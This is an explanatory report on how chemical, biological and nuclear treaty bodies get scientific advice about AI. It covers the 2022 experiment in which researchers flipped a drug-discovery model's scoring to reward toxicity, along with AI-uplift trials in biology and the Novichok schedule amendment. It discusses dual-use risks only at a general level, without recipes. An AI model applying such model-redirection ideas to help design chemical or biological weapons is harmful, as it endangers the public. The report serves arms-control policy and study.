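# How arms control treaty bodies build scientific advice to keep up with AI

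## How weapons treaties get scientific advice

Governments that belong to the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons need advice on how new science affects the rules. They get it from expert boards, the staff of international organisations and scientists on national delegations, who judge, for instance, whether a new way of making a toxic chemical escapes existing controls or whether a new instrument would help inspectors. Artificial intelligence has made this work harder, largely because it develops so quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after the Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened in Geneva. The States Parties, the countries that have joined the BWC, hold a review conference about every five years to examine how the treaty is working, and the tenth need not take place until the end of 2027. AI companies have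 meanwhile replaced their leading models every few months.

### The treaties and their bodies

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out. According to UNEG, the United Nations' network of evaluation offices, the OPCW has 193 member states and about 500 staff. In its draft revised budget for 2025, the OPCW (2024) listed 471 fixed-term posts in its Secretariat, or permanent staff. Inspection teams had 103 of these posts, and the branch that handles declarations, the formal reports in which states list their relevant chemicals, plants and activities, had 24. Inspectors visit chemical plants to check those reports, and the OPCW (2025) approved 210 such industry inspections worldwide for 2026, on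 a total budget of about €82.9 million. A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another country. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states can block one only by a three-quarters majority, according to *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a profile by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

The BWC is older and has much less institutional support. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing it to 190 States Parties, according to Filippa Lentzos's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The BWC has no inspectors and no organisation to carry it out. A support unit of about four officials in the UN's disarmament office in Geneva prepares the meetings and keeps the records.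 A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, and the UN Secretary-General can order an investigation if someone appears to have used a biological weapon.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, monitors nuclear material. It has about 180 member states and roughly 2,500 staff. Its inspectors run safeguards, which are checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept these checks. Inspectors compare a state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with what they measure on site, and cameras and seals cover the time between visits. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium whatever software its designers use, so AI weakens the IAEA's basic method less than it weakens controls on chemicals and microbes.

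### Bans that outlast their lists

The chemical and biological weapons bans depend on what someone intends to do with a substance, a rule treaty lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them count as chemical weapons unless they are held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control.

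The CWC defines chemical weapons by intended use, so even chemicals on none of its lists can count. Water companies buy chlorine, which is unlisted, by the tonne, but anyone who fills a bomb with it has made a chemical weapon. Article I of the BWC applies the same test to microbes and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production". A new nerve agent designed with AI would therefore already be illegal as a weapon, without a conference having to meet first. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a 2021 study by Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, credits this intent-based wording with keeping the BWC comprehensive through advances that its drafters could not have foreseen.

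Inspectors can't work from intent alone and need things they can count, so the CWC has schedules, which are lists of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors check. Its declaration rules for other organic chemicals start at tens of tonnes a year. A laboratory making a few grams of an unlisted poison would usually have nothing to declare, even if it was breaking the treaty by intending the poison as a weapon.

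AI widens this gap. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 experts noted that thousands of potential relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be about as lethal and still fall outside current controls. Chemists also use AI for retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients, and this software could find routes to a known agent from precursors that no schedule covers. New molecules can also be hard to identify, because laboratories commonly match a chemical's spectrum, a kind of fingerprint, against a reference library, which has no entry for a molecule that nobody has made.

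Inspection and monitoring routines can fall behind too. Authorities have long watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but customers of cloud laboratories buy neither. These firms use robots to run experiments that clients send in over the internet, and researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, had identified 15 of them by April 2025. The OPCW group wrote that AI design tools and remote laboratories could "in principle" let a user make a complex molecule without touching the ingredients. It found automated laboratories mostly in advanced research settings so far, but expected them to spread.

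### From a new development to a changed rule

Before a scientific development changes what a treaty body does, people have to notice it and assess what it means for the treaty. Experts then advise governments, governments decide what to do, and officials carry out the decision.

| Step | Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Biological weapons (BWC) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Scientific Advisory Board, Secretariat staff, national delegations | National delegations, invited speakers, outside scientific bodies |
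| Assessing | The board, or a temporary working group under it | Delegates and invited experts at treaty meetings; no standing board |
| Advising | The board reports to the Director-General, who replies in writing and passes the advice to States Parties | Speakers and working papers address delegations directly |
| Deciding | Executive Council and the annual Conference of the States Parties | All States Parties by consensus, mostly at review conferences |
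| Implementing | Secretariat and national governments | National governments |

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), a standing group of 25 independent experts, discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017, seven years before the OPCW announced a dedicated group on the subject. In its 2018 report to a review conference, the board devoted a section to AI and related fields and recommended that the board and the Secretariat keep assessing them. A two-day workshop on AI in chemistry followed in June 2022, and in February 2023 the board called for close monitoring. In July 2024 the Director-General announced a temporary working group, a small expert group with a fixed term and one subject. It worked through 2025 and reported in March 2026.

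The decision to convene a dedicated group came six years after the board's first recommendation, and the group's report was published 20 months after the group was announced. Some of that wait was defensible, since a group that met in 2018 would have spent its year on tools that large language models have since overtaken. Part of the trouble is that relevant advances are hard to notice. The OPCW group pointed out that many of the breakthroughs that matter for chemistry happen in other fields, where a chemical weapons organisation has little expertise of its own.

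Under the BWC, noticing relevant scientific developments depends on which governments have staff to spare. Between the Eighth and Ninth Review Conferences, only twelve States Parties, plus the Non-Aligned Movement as a group, submitted papers on science or science advice, according to *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), written for the International Science Council, a federation of academies and scientific unions. The paper attributes the low number partly to scarce resources.

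A badly framed question can delay the assessment. Scientists can say whether an instrument detects a toxin, but judging whether a particular state has cheated is mostly up to governments. In 2001, one observer called the SAB a "dumping ground" for awkward issues that were only ostensibly technical. The European Union's science advisers try to avoid this problem by writing a scoping paper that settles the exact question before they start.

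Advice can reach delegates quickly without reaching officials at home. The SAB's 2023 review and the Director-General's reply are both dated 22 February. But governments implement these treaties through their own laws, licensing offices and laboratories, and Forman and colleagues observe that advisory bodies seldom have direct access to the people who run them. Delegates have to take the advice back to their capitals and persuade officials there to read it.

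The OPCW's Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, while BWC States Parties adopt texts by consensus, meaning that no state objects. Argentina proposed a "periodic evaluation" of science for the BWC in 1980, but the treaty still has no standing advisory body. A working group that the Ninth Review Conference created has drafted a proposal for one, but SIPRI describes procedural deadlock at the end of 2025. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group's next-to-last session, in August 2026, produced only a brief procedural report.

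The OPCW can act on scientific advice only as fast as its funding allows. In mid-2024 its Secretariat was supporting its early AI work with voluntary contributions and by rewriting some job descriptions, and it planned to include any larger needs in the 2026–2027 budget. Member states adopted that budget on 25 November 2025, about four months before the working group published its final report, which recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers. The Secretariat could have anticipated some of these recommendations from the group's interim summaries, and governments left themselves room to adjust the 2027 figures during 2026. Otherwise, the recommendations would have to wait until 2028 for money from the regular budget.

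### Who chooses the experts

At the OPCW, governments nominate candidates for the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), and the Director-General chooses among them for expertise and geographical spread. This lets one official balance the board, and governments accept the result more readily because they nominated the candidates. The drawback is that chemists cannot serve unless their governments nominate them. Even with the Director-General choosing members, some kept very close relationships with their national delegations, Katie Smallwood found in a 2009 doctoral thesis cited by Revill and colleagues.

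Governments can also each appoint their own experts, as they do for the technical meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiaries. Every state has a seat, and states find it harder to dismiss findings that their own experts helped to write. Large open meetings also bring in more fields and more countries, but they cost more and tend to become political. An interviewee told Revill and colleagues that such a meeting "can look like a political endeavour". The draft BWC body would combine an open group, to which any state could send one expert, with a committee of up to 25 drawn from that group.

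Scientific academies and unions can advise without going through governments. In August 2024 the International Science Council formed its own expert group on the BWC, with members from Egypt, India, Panama, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uganda and the United Kingdom. Foreign ministries did not have to approve the members or listen to them, and the group's influence rested on a six-month grant and two online discussions with the diplomats leading the science negotiations. In the group's advice, Forman and colleagues suggested that each state find its nominee through an open call to its scientists, which would widen the field and leave the formal choice with governments. Forman had earlier been the OPCW's science policy adviser, so the paper's praise for the SAB is partly an insider's view.

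Governments say they want both expertise and representation. Revill and colleagues surveyed BWC States Parties, and 39 of 41 rated technical expertise an important or essential criterion for choosing experts, while 37 of 40 said the same of geographical representation. Only 42 of the 183 States Parties took part, so the figures are a rough guide. The two aims can conflict in very specialised fields. Research on World Health Organization committees found that these fields have few experts anywhere, so a committee that insists on regional balance may miss the people it needs.

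Procedure can protect some of the members' independence, whoever chooses them. Members can declare competing interests, and a chair can steer discussion back to technical questions. Dissent is harder to manage, because in a body like the BWC governments may judge a minority view by its author's nationality. Forman and colleagues propose that reports describe disagreements without giving the nationalities of those who disagree.

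### Comparing the cases

The OPCW, the BWC and the IAEA differ so much that comparing their scientific advice is more useful than comparing their organisation charts. For each piece of advice, it helps to ask who picked the topic, how long the advice took, who had to agree, and what measurably changed.

How topics are chosen affects how quickly a treaty body can get advice. If only a review conference can choose them, a development that appears the following spring may not be considered for more than four years. Choosing topics every year shortens the wait, but Forman and colleagues think even that can be too slow for biology. Governments could also set a framework and let experts choose topics within it, though Revill and colleagues thought this might not be politically feasible for the BWC. The SAB answers the Director-General's questions and also proposes its own subjects.

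How long advice took depends on the starting date used. The OPCW's report on AI came 20 months after the Director-General's announcement and eight years after the board's first recommendation. The shorter figure measures how fast experts work once asked, and the longer one also includes the OPCW's delay in asking them.

Experts must agree, as well as the states that vote. All 15 members of the OPCW's AI group had to accept its findings and recommendations. States that pay late also influence the outcome. In November 2025, the OPCW counted 32 States Parties in arrears and warned that late payments affect its programme.

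A published recommendation changes something only when someone acts on it, for example by amending a schedule, creating a post, changing an inspection routine or revising a national regulation. Each of these actions leaves a dated record that anyone can check. The change may also come somewhere unexpected. In 2016 the SAB took up a question about the molecular structure of chemicals, which seemed remote from diplomats' concerns. It identified no new weapon, but the United Kingdom updated its domestic implementation of the CWC as a result.

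## The 2022 warning from a drug-discovery model

The best-known early warning about AI and chemical weapons came from outside the treaty bodies, from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses machine learning to look for drugs against rare and neglected diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone could misuse software like its own, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never thought about this, and they decided to find out by trying.

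### The conference

Switzerland started the conference, Spiez CONVERGENCE, in 2014. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, organises it with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. The name refers to the merging of chemistry and biology. Chemists now build genetic material from scratch, and factories use enzymes to make chemicals, so an advance in one field can matter to both treaties. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* lists the first five meetings as 2014, 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2022.

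Staff of the two institutions describe their method in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022). The organisers pick topics and speakers from research that could affect arms control treaties. They bring university and company scientists together with officials and ask the scientists, "What harm could your research do?" Many speakers start thinking about the answer before they arrive. The organisers also return to old topics to compare earlier fears with what has happened since. Some participants had once worried that 3D printing would let people make production equipment that export controls restrict, but by 2022 the technology had not developed in the way they feared.

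### Turning the model towards toxicity

The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with other models that predict what each would do in the body. It normally favours molecules predicted to act on a disease target and penalises those predicted to be toxic. For the conference, Ekins and Urbina changed the scoring to reward toxicity and steered the search towards molecules resembling a known nerve agent. They left the program running overnight on a 2015 Mac, and in under six hours it had produced about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold.

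The list included the nerve agent itself and several other known chemical warfare agents, although none of them were in the software's training data. Many of the other molecules were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than the known agents. Urbina told Scientific American that the work felt no different from the company's normal search for medicines. He and Ekins stopped there without narrowing the list down.

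Ekins's company presented the work at Spiez in September 2021. He and Urbina then wrote it up with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their short comment, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, in March 2022. In a later set of slides, Ekins said that the authors left out sensitive details, Spiez Laboratory reviewed the text before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal released the comment before telling the authors. Ekins also asks in the slides whether they should have published at all.

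King's College London publicised the comment as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. The comment itself made a stronger claim, that machine learning dramatically lowered the technical threshold for causing serious harm, although some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology was still necessary. The experiment had not tested this claim.

### Prediction without chemistry

Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules or measured their toxicity, and the team did not check whether a chemist could make them. The toxicity scores came from a model trained on other compounds, and its predictions become less reliable for molecules less like those compounds. The candidates were very different from most of the training compounds, which is a reason to doubt their exact scores. The software also generated real warfare agents, which is better evidence than the scores that it was searching among dangerous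 molecules.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, argues that the experiment demonstrated "the ease of that redirection" and that the hazard does not depend on whether any particular molecule would have worked. This seems right, since anyone who can steer a design model away from poisons can also steer it towards them. But it doesn't settle how much this helps someone who wants a weapon, which chemists began arguing about within weeks.

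### Is design the hard part?

Chris von Csefalvay, who works with the same kinds of model, was an early critic. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), he agreed that such models were easy to reverse and said that people in the field had always known it. He thought the result mattered little because no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible or affordable to make. He also argued that a weapon needs much more than lethality, and that existing agents are already lethal enough for anyone willing to use them. He feared that headlines about killer software would bring regulation that burdened honest researchers without stopping anyone else.

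Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, made a related objection in the journal that had published the warning. Brackmann and colleagues accepted his point that an attacker would find it easier to use an established agent than to develop a new one. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), the same four who wrote the warning, returned to the subject that July in a one-page comment, *A teachable moment for dual-use*.

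Historical experience supports the critics. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation premature until someone showed that the software helped with an actual weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons project.

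Specifying the attacker resolves much of the disagreement. A small group without trained chemists would fail to make and handle the material, even with 40,000 more designs. A state with laboratories and experienced staff can already make agents, and it might value one that inspectors' lists and reference libraries do not cover. Von Csefalvay granted that an agent made without controlled ingredients, or one that escaped detection, would interest an attacker, but he thought the models of 2022 did not help with either.

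Specialists in synthesis planning gave him some support on the ingredients at the time. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) summarises an OPCW workshop held in June 2022, where Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that route-planning software worked well for drug-like molecules but struggled with nerve agents. Even with a good route, a chemist must still work out the reaction conditions, the equipment, the order of the steps and how to isolate the product. Marwin Segler of Microsoft told the same workshop that software could not yet predict well whether a reaction would work or scale up, though he expected progress within five to ten years. The critics therefore had good reasons for their view in 2022, but part of their case depended on limits that researchers were working to remove.

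### Tests of what AI adds

The 2022 experiment used a specialised model, run by people who understood it. After ChatGPT appeared that November, attention moved to general-purpose language models, which can explain, plan and troubleshoot for people with no training. Most published tests of such help concern biology, so they apply to chemical weapons only by analogy.

In January 2024 OpenAI reported an early trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students planned parts of a biological attack, some with its GPT-4 model and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

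Later models did much better on written and computer-based tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But they did worse than the models working alone, which suggests that they often failed to get, or to recognise, the best answer.

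Experts also scored higher with a model's help. In a 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Graders still judged none of the plans fully viable. All of these tests assess only written answers, the part of the work where a language model should help most.

#### In the laboratory

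Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. Until recently, hands-on studies of AI assistance had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, ran a far larger one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence.

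The researchers gave participants goals and safety training but no protocols, and left them to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have both the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without chatbots.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made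 success less likely, to 2.62.

The participants' experience helps explain the modest result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the task of copying and joining DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became surer that a model would have helped.

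This is the best evidence that a lack of hands-on skill still kept novices from producing a virus in 2025. However, only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit on its main measure. It also tested novices working alone with mid-2025 models, which their makers have since replaced several times. A trained biologist could ask better questions and would notice more mistakes, and the experts' written results suggest that such a person might gain more from the models.

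#### AI-designed viruses

Unlike the 2022 molecules, some more recent AI designs have been built and tested. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using models trained on DNA to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on reviewing the risks of such models, records concern that someone could apply a similar approach to small viruses with pandemic potential.

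The experiment doesn't settle the argument about skill, because the researchers started from a well-studied virus, had an expert laboratory, and saw about 19 in 20 designs fail. A virus that infects people would also be much harder to test than one that kills bacteria in a dish. But the result weakens the assumption that computer designs don't work in the laboratory. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* also reports that models can increasingly predict how mutations alter the range of hosts a virus can infect, which researchers once needed animal experiments to learn. These predictions remove some trial and error, though someone still has to make and check the virus.

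#### Automated laboratories

If hands-on skill is the bottleneck, machines that do the lab work matter more than better designs. Richard Bourne of the University of Leeds told the OPCW workshop in 2022 about a reactor that chooses its own next experiment. It ran 46 experiments in 37 hours, using 200 milligrams of material in each, and found the most efficient conditions for a reaction. Bourne raised the possibility that such automated cycles could also serve chemical weapons research.

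According to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, other researchers quickly questioned a November 2023 paper in *Nature* which reported that an AI-guided laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials. A system like Bourne's optimises a reaction that a chemist has already chosen and set up, in a laboratory that someone has already equipped. The OPCW working group wrote that such laboratories could reduce reliance on human expertise. None of the studies described here measured how much such a laboratory would help an untrained person.

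The tests support what the sceptics of 2022 said about novices, but the sceptics' case is weaker for everyone else. Models have become very good at the written part of the work, and AI-written genomes have functioned in a laboratory. Researchers have done far fewer tests with trained people, who have the skills to use what the models provide.

### Why the warning came from outside

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had been close to this subject since 2012, when it noted the growth of databases of biologically active chemicals, the sort of data that a design model learns from. It would still have had difficulty learning of the 2022 result from its usual sources. Drug designers knew that they could reverse their models, as von Csefalvay pointed out, but they had little reason to write it down, so a board that follows the literature will miss a risk that they take for granted. Urbina and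 colleagues, who published the warning, knew of no significant public discussion of the risk.

The Swiss organisers had treaty knowledge but no design model, and their invitation brought in a company that had one. The company had no record in arms control and had never connected its work with weapons. Few of the governments that nominate the OPCW's board would have thought of a drug-software company in Raleigh, but the organisers at Spiez needed no nominations, and no state had to approve what they published. Schmidt and Mogl stated in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016*, a presentation for the OPCW, that the laboratory was responsible for its reports and that these did not reflect an official Swiss position.

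Spiez still has close ties to the treaty system. The OPCW has designated the laboratory to analyse samples, and in a 2022 speech its Director-General called it a prolific contributor to the organisation's reference library of chemical data (OPCW, 2022). In November 2018 the laboratory briefed diplomats at the OPCW's review conference in a talk, *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018* (Mogl and Schmidt, 2018). The Spiez CONVERGENCE conference informally supplements the treaty system, and one country pays much of its cost and chooses the guests.

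Treaty bodies could also ask developers to examine their own tools before a meeting, which worked in this case. The OPCW's board can invite outside speakers, and it could have made this request after discussing AI in 2017. One good result doesn't show that the method is reliable, though. It depends on organisers guessing well about whom to ask, and they can also worry about the wrong thing, as they did with 3D printing. Meetings outside the treaty bodies have continued. In 2026 CNS, a US research centre on non-proliferation, brought more than 100 people, including staff of leading AI companies, to a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in Asilomar, California.

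### Who took it up

The US government reacted first. Ekins briefed White House science and security officials in March 2022, the month the paper was published. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, invited him in August, and the FBI also called him.

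Ekins was the first invited speaker at the OPCW's workshop on AI in chemistry on 16 June 2022, three months after publication and nine months after the talk at Spiez. The OPCW ran the workshop with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). Saeed and colleagues list 30 participants, 16 of whom sat on the Scientific Advisory Board, so the warning reached most of the OPCW's advisers in person. The workshop itself grew out of the board's own 2018 recommendation, and only the opening talk can be credited to the paper. Like Ekins's recommendations, the workshop's conclusions included more training to help scientists recognise possible misuse, guidance from AI ethics institutes, and building on the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a code for chemists that the OPCW had supported.

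The OPCW's Director-General opened the next Spiez conference that September, and Ekins spoke there again. Four years after publication, the OPCW working group used the 2022 study as its example of how design models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemicals. The group recommended that the Secretariat keep a current list of companies offering AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and warn those companies of the risks.

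The BWC had no standing scientific body to invite Ekins and no equivalent of the OPCW's workshop. His slides list no BWC meeting among his 2022 engagements, although the paper concerned both biological and chemical weapons.

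## The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board and the Novichok amendment

Article VIII of the CWC provides by name for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose members made up about half of Ekins's audience in June 2022. According to OPCW (2021), no other advisory board has its own provision in a disarmament treaty. Governments have changed the CWC's schedules only once, after a poisoning in England in 2018, and the board advised the Director-General during that process.

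### How the board works

States agreed on the board's terms in December 1997, seven months after the CWC entered into force. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Director-General must consult governments before choosing the 25 members from the governments' nominees. Members may work for universities, chemical companies or defence organisations, but they sit as individuals and do not represent their countries. They serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of two.

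Members sit as individuals but can still have ties to a government. According to the UK government, one scientist who joined in January 2020 worked at its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and had been senior scientific adviser for the clean-up of Salisbury after the 2018 poisoning. People with that experience are useful to the board, and few of them work outside governments. The rules require members to tell the Director-General about any activity that might affect their impartiality. The Director-General informs the others and can ask the member to stop the activity.

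The board meets in private, and governments take no part in its exchange with the Director-General beyond formally noting the written reply. Members try to agree on their conclusions, and if they can't, the report records the minority view. The Director-General replied to the board's June 2019 report 87 days later, welcoming its suggestion of a forensic adviser but promising only that the Secretariat would explore how to arrange one.

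The board also writes a survey of scientific developments for each review conference. It spent about five years preparing the 2018 survey and published it that April, seven months before the conference met.

Narrower subjects go to temporary working groups, which a board member chairs and outside experts can join. The board reviews a group's report but can't alter it. A group on verification ran from March 2013 to May 2015, and one on investigative science from February 2018 to December 2019. The group on AI had only a year because AI was changing so quickly.

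The Director-General can also put a question directly to the board in a request for advice, which is much faster. The board's 2023 report to the review conference lists only one completed request for the preceding period, on new types of nerve agent (OPCW, 2023).

### From Salisbury to a new schedule

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. The British government identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed in secret. The government said it was highly likely that Russia was implicated, but Russia denied involvement.

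The board already knew the name Novichok from a former Soviet scientist's book. According to the OPCW, it had discussed Novichoks in 2011, and before the 2013 review conference it said it had "insufficient information" to comment on whether they existed. It did not recommend changing the schedules, and pointed out that the CWC's definition of toxic chemicals would cover such agents anyway.

After Salisbury the process took 826 days, or about 27 months.

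| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Salisbury poisoning | |
| 2 May 2018 | Director-General publishes the request for the board's advice | 59 |
| 3 July 2018 | Board reports | 62 |
| 16 October 2018 | United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose additions | 105 |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends them | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 85 |
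| 27 November 2019 | Conference of the States Parties adopts Western and Russian proposals | 232 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies all states | 13 |
| 7 June 2020 | Changes enter into force | 180 |

In the first 59 days, an OPCW mission collected samples, and tests by several laboratories confirmed the British identification of the chemical. In the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018), the Director-General asked the board what the open literature contained about such chemicals, including whether anyone had made them, how toxic they were, how to detect and treat them, and whether any schedule covered them. He also asked governments to send what they knew by the end of May.

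The board identified several relevant chemical families but found almost no reliable data on them and no legitimate use for any. It advised the Secretariat to prepare inspectors and laboratories for another case, urged governments to share data, and recommended considering a change to the schedules. Three days before the report, two people in nearby Amesbury had come into contact with the same agent, and one of them later died.

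Governments gave the board little help. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a UNIDIR study, Kelle (2022) reports that only Russia publicly acknowledged answering the request. Russia sent papers and patents it had already cited to suggest that Western countries had invented Novichoks, but Kelle found that they did not show this. Kelle worked at the OPCW until 2019 and credits the board's former secretary with much of the study's thinking, so this is partly an insider's account.

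#### Two proposals

The Western proposal covered two families of chemicals, each defined by a pattern with four variable parts. Two of the parts can each take 880 forms, and the other two can combine in 386,760 ways. By Kelle's estimate, this gives about 300 billion possible molecules, before counting some further variations. Russia objected that many of them might not be very toxic. Its own package, submitted on 29 November 2018, had five groups. Its final version named only seven chemicals from the Western families. It also included compounds from 1980s US Army patents that are unrelated to Novichoks.

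The Executive Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus, with Russia dissociating itself from the decision but not blocking it. In February 2019 the Council rejected the Russian package. The Secretariat had found that one group, of 14 chemicals, did not meet the treaty's criteria for Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, and Russia had submitted all five groups together. On 9 April Russia objected to the Council's decision on the Western proposal and Burundi objected to its rejection of the Russian package, which sent both proposals to the Conference that November.

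Several states suggested that the board draft a compromise, but the Secretariat replied that only States Parties can propose changes to the schedules, as the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) explains. The board's terms do let it advise on a state's proposal. Governments worked out the compromise instead. Russia dropped the disputed group, the Western sponsors refused to merge the texts, and the Conference adopted both with one fall of the gavel. Richard Guthrie, who was in the room, wrote in CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) that the adoption took a few seconds and that delegates applauded.

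### What made it quick

The schedules had stood unchanged for more than 20 years, so a decision within 21 months of the attack was fast. This was partly due to the CWC's amendment rules. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which no state votes against it, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. For technical changes to the annexes, Article XV offers a shorter route with deadlines and no ratification. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Council must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. On the Western proposal, the Director-General took 59 days and the Council took 90.

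A change that the Council recommends passes automatically unless a state objects within 90 days. Russia objected after 85 days. If it had not objected, the Western additions would have entered into force around October 2019, about eight months earlier than they did. However, Russia would have had less reason to expect anything from its own proposal, and the Conference might not have ended in consensus.

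It also helped that the Secretariat knew of no industrial or commercial use for the chemicals, so there were no factories to inspect and no companies to lobby against the listing. In its own proposal, Russia accepted that chemicals of this type belonged on Schedule 1. States still disagreed about how many to list and who had made the one used in Salisbury, but the Conference did not have to settle the second question.

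National law added some delay at the end of the process. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) set 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect for all States Parties. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) lists them as in force for Canada, one of the sponsors, only from 5 February 2021.

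### Eighteen years on sedating chemicals

The board had worried for much longer about chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and strong painkillers. Police or soldiers could spray them to knock people out. The CWC permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement but doesn't define "law enforcement". Guthrie describes such ambiguities as deliberate, part of the compromises that produced the treaty.

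In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. In April 2003 the Scientific Advisory Board told the first review conference that there was unlikely to be a compound with a wide enough margin between the dose that sedates and the dose that kills. The board returned to the subject in 2008, noting that drug research was finding many new compounds that act on the brain. In 2014 Australia replaced the label "incapacitants" with "central nervous system-acting chemicals", which gave states a more precise subject to discuss. The board reviewed its earlier advice in April 2016. By November 2019 Australia, Switzerland and the United States were preparing a draft decision.

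The Conference adopted the decision on central nervous system-acting chemicals on 1 December 2021, more than 18 years after the board's first advice on them, and did so by a contested vote instead of by consensus. Under the decision, spraying these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The Conference's decision on the Novichoks came less than 17 months after the board's report.

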